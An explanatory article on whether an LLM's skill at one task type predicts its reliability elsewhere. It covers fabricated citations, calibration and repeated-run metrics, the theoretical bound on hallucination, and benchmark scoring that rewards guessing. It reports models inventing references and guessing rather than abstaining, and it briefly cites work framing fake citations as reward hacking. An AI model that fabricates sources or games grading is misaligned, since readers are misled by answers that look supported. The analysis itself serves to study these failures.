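# Whether performance on one task type predicts a language model's reliability on others

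## The inference from one task to another, and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it. The same model can write an essay, recall a date, repair a program or handle a customer's refund. Few users test it on all of these. They see it do one thing well and form an expectation about the rest, which is an inference from one task type to another. A task type is a class of tasks that call for the same kind of work and the same method of grading, such as recalling facts, writing an argument or fixing code.

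A psychologist might ask a model for a literature review on binge eating disorder and receive a well organised, sensibly argued text with some two dozen references. The psychologist can judge the argument by reading it. Checking the references would mean looking each one up, so the psychologist relies on the quality of the argument instead. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write six reviews on mental health topics, then looked up the 176 references it supplied. Thirty-five of the works did not exist. Of the 141 real ones, 33 had the wrong year and 64 had an error of some kind. The fabricated references were hard to spot because 33 of them came with a DOI, the permanent identifier of a published article, and 21 of those DOIs led to a real article about something else.

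The problem persists in models newer than GPT-4o. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to fill the gap. The five models released in 2026 invented a work in 35.3% of responses and got every bibliographic field right in 31.8%. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, matched 78.3% of GPT-5.5's references to a real publication when the model did little reasoning and 84.8% when it did more. Their task was easier because GPT-5.5 could pick any twenty relevant works, and a reference could count even without a working identifier.

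Invented references also get past human readers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in four research archives and estimated that 146,932 hallucinated ones entered those archives in 2025. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model gives as fact. The estimate is the number of untraceable references beyond those expected from the rate before language models spread, so it can't identify which references were hallucinated or explain why the papers' authors kept them. Zhao and colleagues also followed biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review.

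People extend only some observations from one task to another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collects 18,972 human generalisations from one question to another, across 79 tasks, and people's expectations did not change for most pairs of questions. The important question is therefore whether the inference is sound in the cases where people make it.

### Four premises

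To get from an excellent essay to trustworthy dates and citations, a reader needs four premises:

1. A well-argued answer shows competence in its subject.
2. Competence extends across task types, so a model that has it for essays has it for facts too.
3. Competence brings reliability.
4. Where reliability fails, the model gives a sign, such as a hedge, a low stated confidence or a refusal.

The premises are mostly reasonable for a human author. Someone who can write a good review of the research on binge eating disorder has usually read that research, and gets both the argument and the references from that reading. A language model may get the argument and the references in different ways, so each premise needs its own evidence.

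The claim that a good answer shows competence is partly a claim about fluency, which is how grammatical, coherent and well organised a text is, whether or not its content is true. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) separates formal competence, the command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the use of language to reason and to deal with the world. It found functional competence uneven in the models of its day. That finding is now dated, but the distinction still holds, as does the paper's warning against judging an ability from single examples.

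In the third premise, reliability means how far a user can depend on the model's answers. It covers how often the answers are right, whether they stay right when the same question is asked again, whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it declines to answer when it should.

The premise about warning signs matters in practice because a user can tolerate failures that the model flags. Models differ in how often they give such warnings. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of requests on the ground that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%. Each of the other 24 models declined fewer than 3%, and most declined none.

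### Three questions that people run together

Evidence on the inference is easy to misread, because "does A predict B?" can stand for any of these:

- Do models that are better at A also tend to be better at B?
- Given how one model does on A, how often will it be right on B?
- Does the quality of one answer show that this same answer is true?

A small table of invented models shows how far the answers can come apart.

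| Invented model | Essays that graders rate as good | Correct citations in its good essays | Correct citations in its other essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Birch | 80% | 12% | 12% |
| Cedar | 85% | 45% | 45% |
| Dogwood | 95% | 48% | 48% |

The models rank in the same order on essays as on citations, but a model's essay score is a poor guide to how often its citations will be right. Dogwood writes a good essay 95% of the time and gets fewer than half its citations right. Knowing the other models' results would not help much, because a new model that scored 83% on essays might score near Birch's 12% on citations or near Cedar's 45%. Nor can a reader judge the citations in a Dogwood essay by the essay's quality, since they are wrong as often in its good essays as in its weak ones.

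Pooling the data in this table would make essay quality appear to predict citation accuracy, even though it does not within any one model. A researcher might collect 100 essays from each model, all with the same number of citations, and sort the 400 by quality without noting which model wrote which. About 30% of the citations in the good essays would then be correct, compared with about 21% in the others. The whole difference arises because Cedar and Dogwood wrote more of the good essays. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for the general mistake of reading a pattern among groups as a fact about their members.

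Mobini and colleagues found something similar in real data. GPT-5.5 gives a short summary of its reasoning with its answer, and they scored each summary for signs of care, such as expressing uncertainty or checking that a work exists. More reasoning effort raised both the care scores and the share of real references. But within either effort setting, summaries that sounded more careful did not consistently come with more real references.

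Real scores also show the gap between ranking models and predicting a rate. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models as agents, which act through software tools, on 507 simulated business tasks in five domains. Across the fourteen models that they tested without further training, the published scores for retail and for auto insurance have a rank correlation of about 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. So a model that does better on retail usually does better on insurance. Now take three models with almost the same retail score:

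| Model | Retail | Auto insurance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 67.65% | 65.30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.21% | 29.65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.62% | 8.30% |

These differences are far larger than the standard errors, which are about four points or less. The two domains also look much alike, since in both a simulated user makes a request, the agent follows a policy, and a program checks the resulting database. Performance can differ even between parts of what looks like one task. Topaz and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, respectively, but Opus 4.6 named the authors correctly for 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet 4.5 for 28.7%.

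### Measuring reliability on 100 questions

A knowledge task is a question whose answer is factually right or wrong and can't be worked out from the question alone, such as the year a paper was published. Given 100 of these tasks, a model might answer 60 correctly, 5 partly correctly and 25 wrongly, and decline 10. These four grades come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. A partly correct answer is right but not precise enough, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8.

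| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| Abstention rate | declined ÷ all questions | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (partly correct + wrong + declined) | 25 ÷ 40 = 62.5% |
| Omniscience Index | 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions | 35 |

Readers most often misunderstand the hallucination rate. A rate of 62.5% means that when the model failed to give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one 62.5% of the time, not that 62.5% of all its answers were wrong. Of the 90 answers it attempted, 25 were wrong, or 28%.

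Abstention, which is declining to answer or admitting ignorance, affects these measures differently. If the same model guessed at the 10 questions it declined and got 2 right and 8 wrong, its accuracy would rise to 62%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, to 87%, and its index would fall to 29. The choice of denominator matters as much in published results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested, at 10.2% of all responses, but it declined about half the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0%.

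Calibration and discrimination both concern confidence. Suppose the model assigns a confidence to each of its 90 attempts, and a partly correct answer counts as incorrect.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Fully correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% |

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) group answers by confidence and measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size. Here the model is overconfident by 10 points in both groups, so it scores 0.90.

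Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, pairs every right answer with every wrong one and gives the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting a tie as half. With 60 right answers and 30 wrong ones, there are 1,800 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 of them, the two tie in 800, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 200. The AUROC is therefore (800 + 400) ÷ 1,800, or 0.67. Confidence assigned at random would score about 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

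A model can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. If it gave all 90 answers a confidence of 67%, its calibration would be nearly perfect, because 60 of the 90 are right, but its discrimination would be 0.5. The user would know how many answers to distrust but not which ones. The two measures have also changed separately in practice. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent ones were clearly better calibrated, while discrimination had generally improved on customer service tasks but not on general assistant tasks.

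A model is consistent if its answers are equally correct when a task is repeated or reworded. Measuring this requires running the questions more than once. Suppose that over four runs the model gets 50 of the 100 questions right every time, 30 right in none of the runs, and 20 right in two. Accuracy still averages 60%. For repeated runs, Rabanser and colleagues use the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the model got a question right. A question it always or never gets right contributes 1, and one it gets right half the time contributes 0, so the score is 0.80. A model that was wrong every time would score 1, so the score should be read alongside accuracy. For rewording, they divide accuracy on the paraphrased questions by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. If the model got 60 of the original questions right and 54 of the paraphrased ones, the score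 would be 0.90.

Two further measures of repeated attempts have confusingly similar names. Pass@k, whose standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced for customer service agents, is the chance that all k succeed. For a single task on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

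- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p = 0.9, then over k = 4 attempts the chance of at least one success (pass@4) is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. A programmer whose tests can identify a working attempt can use pass@4, but a company whose agent has to handle the same kind of refund correctly four times in a row needs pass^4.

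Because p is unknown in practice, Yao and colleagues estimate both measures from n runs of each task, c of which succeed. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), and the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), each averaged over tasks. For example, nine successes in ten runs of a task give a pass^4 of 126 ÷ 210 = 0.60 and a pass@4 of 1.

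The formula p^k holds for a single task but not for an average over many tasks. In the 100-question example, pass^4 is 50% and pass@4 is 70%, because 50 questions were answered correctly every time and 70 at least once. Raising the average accuracy of 60% to the fourth power would have given 13%. The same gap appears with real agents. Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 succeeds in 66.50% of single attempts and solves 47.53% of tasks in all twenty attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 0.03%. Qwen3.8-27B succeeds in 51.70% of single attempts. It solves 89.35% of tasks at least once but only 10.93% all twenty times, so it solves most tasks only some of the time. Running each task once cannot distinguish these patterns, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) objects that published scores too often rest on a single run per task.

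### How developers train a model

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict what text is likely to come next in a passage. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. Preference optimisation follows, training the model toward the answers that people prefer when they compare several. Developers may also add reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, for instance when the model writes a program that passes its tests.

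Different training stages reward different things, and truth is only sometimes among them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that preference training rewards answers that look supported. A citation can make an answer look supported whether or not the cited work exists.

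## Why training on text can make a model fluent and still wrong

A base model learns by predicting text. Training software shows it the start of a passage, checks how much probability it gave to the word that came next, and adjusts the model to make that word more probable. After billions of adjustments, the model gives "month" a high probability after "the committee meets on the first Tuesday of every" and "giraffe" almost none. The procedure does not label statements as true or false.

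Training on text makes recurring patterns easy to learn. Millions of documents follow the same rules of spelling and grammar, and many share the same conventions of argument, with a claim, evidence, an objection and a reply. References also have a regular form, with surnames, a year, a title and a journal, so a model can learn to write a convincing one without learning which works exist. But no rule connects a person to a birthday, and a particular birthday may appear in only one document. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to labelling photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it gets enough labelled photographs, but it can't learn to work out a pet's birthday from a photograph, however many it gets.

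A thought experiment separates the two kinds of learning. Suppose we train one model on an enormous collection of text and another on a copy in which we have swapped everyone's birthday with someone else's, so that nobody keeps their own date. We make the same swaps throughout the copy and change ages, star signs and anniversaries to match.

Suppose two models are trained on copies of the same text, except that every birthday in the second copy is false. The models will write equally well, because the grammar and arguments are the same in both copies and a false date is no harder to predict than a true one. If a user asks for a short life of Albert Einstein, both will produce a tidy paragraph, but only the first will correctly give his birthday as 14 March. The second will be wrong about every birthday it has learned, and readers won't be able to tell from its prose.

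Real training text isn't shuffled, so the experiment can't show how often fluent models are wrong. Fluency and knowledge depend on different properties of the text, so a model can have one without the other, though they may well improve together when a developer trains a larger model on more text.

### From judging text to writing it

The first model will also get some birthdays wrong, even though every date in its text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, explains this by comparing writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. It proves that, for a model that fits its training text well, writing without errors is at least as hard as judging. Such a model will therefore make errors where nobody could reliably tell valid text from invalid text.

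The proof starts from a finite set of plausible texts, divided into a set V of |V| valid texts and a set E of |E| errors. Let p(x) be the probability of a text x in the kind of writing from which the training data are sampled. That writing is assumed to contain no errors, but because the data are only a sample of it, some valid texts never appear in them. The model gives x the probability q(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E. The proof then has four steps.

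1. Set up a classification problem, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Toss a coin. On heads, draw a text according to p, which will be valid. On tails, pick an error from E at random. The task is to say which kind of text came up.
2. Use the model as the classifier. If q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, label the text valid, and otherwise label it an error. The share of texts that this rule labels wrongly is err_iiv.
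3. Consider the errors that the rule labels valid. Each comes up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so it adds that much to err_iiv. But the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to err.
4. Consider the valid texts that the rule labels errors. If they have a total probability of m under p, they add m/2 to err_iiv. A model that fits its training text gives roughly the same total, m, to everything below the threshold. Valid texts can take up only a little of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

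Adding the last two steps gives the bound:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures how far the model is from fitting its training text in the sense that step 4 needs. It is the difference between the total probabilities that q and p give to the texts above the threshold. Requiring δ to be small is a much weaker condition than calibration in the usual sense, since it compares only two totals at a single threshold. Kalai and colleagues also show why ordinary training should make δ small. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements.

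### A thousand birthdays

Suppose users ask a base model for the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often. The model has learned 800 of the dates. The other 200 never appeared in its training data, so for those it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 days of the year. For each question, |V| is the number of valid answers and |E| is the number of wrong ones. Here |V| is 2, because the right date and "I don't know" are both valid, and |E| is 364, because every other date is wrong.

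| Term | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| err_iiv | Share of answers that the classifier labels wrongly | 0.10 |
| \|V\|/\|E\| | Valid answers per wrong answer | 2 ÷ 364 = 0.0055 |
| δ | Gap in total probability above the threshold | 0 |
| Bound on err | 2 × 0.10 − 0.0055 − 0 | 0.1945 |

err_iiv comes from the 200 unknown people. Each possible date for them has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore rejects 20% of the right answers, which make up half of the test. It labels all the wrong dates correctly. The gap δ is zero because the only answers above the threshold are the 800 learned dates, which together have 80% of the probability under both p and q.

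The bound therefore means the model must be wrong at least 19.5% of the time. Its actual error rate is 19.9%, because it guesses on a fifth of the questions and is right on one guess in 365.

### Facts that appear once

The 20% share of missing birthdays in the example was an assumption. For real training data, somebody would have to estimate that share, and Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. For example, a dataset might contain ten mentions of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each from two obituaries. Two of the ten mentions are of people who appear once, so the estimated chance that the next mention will be of someone new is 20%.

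This leads to the paper's best-known result, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts. This holds even if the model memorises every date it has seen, because the share of facts that appear once indicates how many dates it hasn't seen at all.

The 20% is also slightly rounded. The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99% and subtracts some corrections:

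err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, leaving out examples where the text says "I don't know", and N is the number of examples. With sr = 0.20, 364 wrong dates, δ = 0 and 100 million examples, the minimum error rate is 18.0%. With one million examples it falls to 7.7%, because the correction for chance is much larger. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple learner that memorises every date in the data and guesses the rest in proportion. With 100 million examples its error rate would be at most 20.1%, so the 18.0% minimum could not be raised much.

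The minimum error rate depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, which varies by type of fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a separate bound for each type. Most national capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, so the bound for capitals is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The same base model could therefore be almost always right about capitals and wrong about a fifth of birthdays, while writing about both in the same way.

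Simulations support the theory. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns varied the share of facts that appeared once and found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with that share. When they gave extra weight in training to 312 examples, about 6% of the data, the model became less calibrated and its hallucination rate in some cases halved, as expected from a bound that subtracts δ. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) suggests that anyone with the training data can estimate hallucination from simple counts if the model is well calibrated, but users of commercial models rarely have that data.

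The theory fits invented references less well. Scholars publicise their work, so a typical paper appears on a web page, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues accept that few references should therefore appear only once, yet models often get references wrong. The theory sets only a lower bound on errors, so this doesn't contradict it, but something else must cause many of the errors. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

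Their general bound also covers models that judge validity badly because they represent the problem badly. Their example is the trigram model, an old type of language model that chose each word based on the two before it. It can't tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind" when the pronoun came earlier in the sentence, so it is wrong at least half the time on an even mix of the two. In a modern example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because language models process text in chunks of several letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one.

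### Why errors survive post-training

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to abstain, and several common methods do reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist largely because of how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. An answer with probability c of being right therefore earns c points on average, so a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. On average, guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

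They checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its instructions may put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors. OpenAI's article shows the effect on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
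| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If one point were taken off for each wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini would rank higher, with −4 points per 100 questions compared with −51 for o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state such a penalty. The test-maker chooses a confidence threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability c of being right then earns, on average:

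c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only above the threshold. The table shows the results for an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 80% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Decline |

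The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. The version in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives the correct penalty, 3. A few benchmarks already penalise wrong answers, including the one behind the Omniscience Index, whose penalty of 1 corresponds to t = 0.5.

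The *Nature* version adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions normally, then again with a simple safeguard, in which it answered each question twice and declined if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The safeguard cut wrong answers for all four models but also lowered their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61% and Grok 4 from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. But with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.43 to 0.52 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.21.

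In a second round, the instructions stated the scoring rule. The models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment and the arithmetic show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how much of the guessing in a finished model comes from those scores. The link is plausible because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, developers consider benchmark results when they choose data, methods and models. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests for references in the test by Topaz and colleagues, which suggests that developers can also resist the incentive to favour guessing.

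### Where the bound stops

Kalai and colleagues reject the common summary of their work, that language models will always hallucinate. Their bound guarantees errors only for models with a small δ, which in practice means base models, and a finished model doesn't have to keep δ small. Training the model with 200 unknown birthdays to answer "I don't know" for all of them reduces its error rate to zero. The probability of "I don't know" is then above the threshold for a fifth of the questions, although that answer never appears in the original text, so δ rises to 0.20. This brings the bound slightly below zero, where it no longer rules out any error rate. Kalai and colleagues also give a simpler example, a program that looks up a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else.

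There is some evidence that post-training makes models less calibrated, though not always in a useful way. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. A model must lose calibration to escape the bound, but that alone doesn't make it more truthful, since an overconfident model is also badly calibrated.

The errors don't come from writing one word at a time, because the proof uses only the probabilities that a model gives to whole texts. It therefore applies to any system that fits the distribution of its training text, whatever its design. Search doesn't remove the problem with scoring, because a model that searches and finds nothing still gains by guessing under 0-1 grading.

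The result for facts seen once is narrower than the general bound, because it assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, but many other facts don't. For example, a Norwegian surname is some evidence of a Norwegian birthplace, and a model can use such clues to beat chance on people it has never read about. The proof also leaves out the falsehoods in real training data, which can only add to the errors.

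### Errors on facts the model can state

The birthday example and the facts-seen-once result both concern facts that the model lacks. Hu, Tong and colleagues tested whether models also fail on facts they can supply in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026). They paired scientists with very similar careers and wrote a description that fitted both, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose the scientist who matched, without web search. They also asked it separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. In a control condition, they put both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

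The results below are for 2,925 questions, with each model in its low-effort or non-reasoning setting.

| Model | Wrong with names only | Wrong with profiles supplied | Both facts right when asked separately | Wrong choice among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.23% | 3.38% | 59.52% | 34.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90% | 0.17% | 76.34% | 18.99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.76% | 0.00% | 85.54% | 7.91% |
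| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.50% | 0.00% | 97.13% | 2.01% |

When asked for the two facts separately, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave both correctly for about three quarters of the questions, but it still chose the wrong scientist in nearly a fifth of those cases, which made up 61% of all its errors. Missing knowledge also mattered, because every model was wrong more often when it failed at least one of the separate questions, though the difference was modest for DeepSeek (41% against 34%). The near-perfect results with profiles show that the models could do the comparison, but they had trouble using the right fact when the prompt didn't supply it. More reasoning reduced Claude's error rate to 6.22% and DeepSeek's to 10.56%, helped GPT-5.2 only slightly and did nothing for Gemini.

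Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to priors, associations so common in the training text that they outweigh the details of the prompt. Every model in every setting made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which contradicts the simplest version of this idea, that models prefer the more famous name. Hu and colleagues propose instead that the strong associations are specific ones, such as between a person and an institution or a prize. This remains a hypothesis, because they had no access to the models' training data and couldn't count those associations. Their formal model adds little support. In its main version, they assume that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates, so it is unsurprising that the more frequent association wins.

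A second test used 500 everyday choices in which a familiar cue pointed to the wrong action. It was inspired by the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, since people usually walk short distances, but the car has to be there to be washed. Gemini was wrong on 3.6% of the questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%. Gemini had helped to write the scientist questions, so its lead on those may be partly an artefact. Hu and colleagues also designed both tests to provoke errors, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

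### Embers of autoregression

Researchers have suspected since at least the time of GPT-4 that text prediction affects how models perform on other tasks. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) named the effect after autoregression, which means predicting each word from those before it. They expected models to do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. They tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

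One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message, but GPT-4 got 51% of messages right when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely strings of words. The size of the shift mattered as well. Internet users often hide spoilers with a shift of 13, which is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

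That answer is good English but has almost nothing to do with the message. The 2024 journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, uses Bayes' rule to explain why a model might produce it. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor is how well the output accounts for the input, and the second is how likely the output is as text in general. When the model can't decode the letters reliably, several outputs remain plausible, and the second factor favours the one that reads most naturally. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that unlikely answers are harder for models than likely ones, not that models can't produce them. Most of their tests used plain prompts that didn't ask the model to work step by step.

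Later models have narrowed the gap. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters. On shift ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also sorted words better in alphabetical order than in reverse once the researchers made the lists harder by starting every word with the same letter. Even where accuracy was equal, o1-preview sometimes wrote much more hidden reasoning for the rare version of a task.

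In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random letters instead of a message and asked which shift had produced them. All 26 possible shifts were equally plausible, but each model favoured some over others, and the favoured shifts differed between models.

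## Whether a well-argued answer is more likely to be true

A good argument is evidence that a model's answer is true only if the model argues well for a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. The larger the difference, the stronger the evidence. Knowing how often well-argued answers are right isn't enough to establish that difference. If a model gets most questions right and argues every answer well, most of its well-argued answers will be right, but the arguments won't help a reader tell which answers are right.

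### Two writers with the same accuracy

Bayes' rule turns the difference into a probability. In terms of odds, where 7 to 3 means a 70% chance:

odds after seeing a good argument = odds before × P(good argument | right) ÷ P(good argument | wrong)

Statisticians call the last part, one probability divided by the other, the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the argument does not change the odds.

In an invented example, a person and a language model each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. The person argues well in 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, because someone who doesn't know a subject usually struggles to write about it. The model argues well in 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones.

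| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Well-argued right answers | 560 | 686 |
| Well-argued wrong answers | 60 | 285 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.03 |
| Chance that a well-argued answer is right | 90% | 71% |
| Chance that a badly argued answer is right | 37% | 48% |
| AUROC of argument quality | 0.80 | 0.515 |

A good argument raises the odds that the person's answer is right from 7 to 3 to 28 to 3, or 90%, but it barely changes the odds for the model. Because the model is a much better writer, its good arguments are nearly useless as evidence. A bad argument from the model lowers the chance that its answer is right from 70% to 48%, but the model writes only 29 bad arguments in 1,000 answers.

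A reader used to human authors might apply the person's ratio to the model, and would then be 90% confident in answers that are right 71% of the time. A better starting point is the model's accuracy on the kind of question being asked, which can differ greatly between, say, national capitals and birthdays.

### How far form separates from content

The model's 95% is an assumption, but there is reason to expect a high figure. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, by Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, treats formal and functional competence as separate abilities, so a model could write well and still reason badly or get facts wrong. Part of the argument comes from neuroscience. The brain areas that respond to sentences respond little to arithmetic or logic, and some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do sums and play chess. If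 people can still think after losing most of their language, it might also be possible to use language well without much of the thought that normally goes with it.

The form of an argument can't be fully separated from its content. Even in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader needs to know something about trophies and suitcases to tell what "it" refers to. Arguments depend on content even more. If a review reports that a trial enrolled 40 patients and later gives results for 55, it is badly argued, and at least one of its statements is false. An argument without contradictions or invalid steps is therefore free of some kinds of error.

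But an argument that looks sound can start from a false premise. For example, an answer might say that a committee reported in 1987 and the treaty dates from 1988, so the report can't have quoted the treaty. The reasoning is valid even if the dates are wrong, and a reader can't check the dates from the text alone. The objection is therefore strongest for tasks such as mathematical proof, where the text contains nearly everything the reader needs, and weakest for knowledge tasks.

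Evidence from persuasion experiments is mixed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares how far people move toward true and false claims. With bare hints, participants were as likely to move from a true claim to a false one as the reverse. In conversations, true claims had an advantage, perhaps because defending a false position leads to contradictions or faulty reasoning that people can detect. In a later experiment, this advantage was larger for human persuaders than for language models, and statistically significant only for the humans.

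That result fits the table, where arguing for a false answer reduces a person's persuasiveness more than the model's. The difference may be smaller for honest mistakes. The human persuaders did worst when they argued for claims they knew to be false, so part of their disadvantage may have come from difficulty lying. A person who sincerely believes a wrong date doesn't have that difficulty, and may defend it as well as a right one.

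### Persuading people with facts

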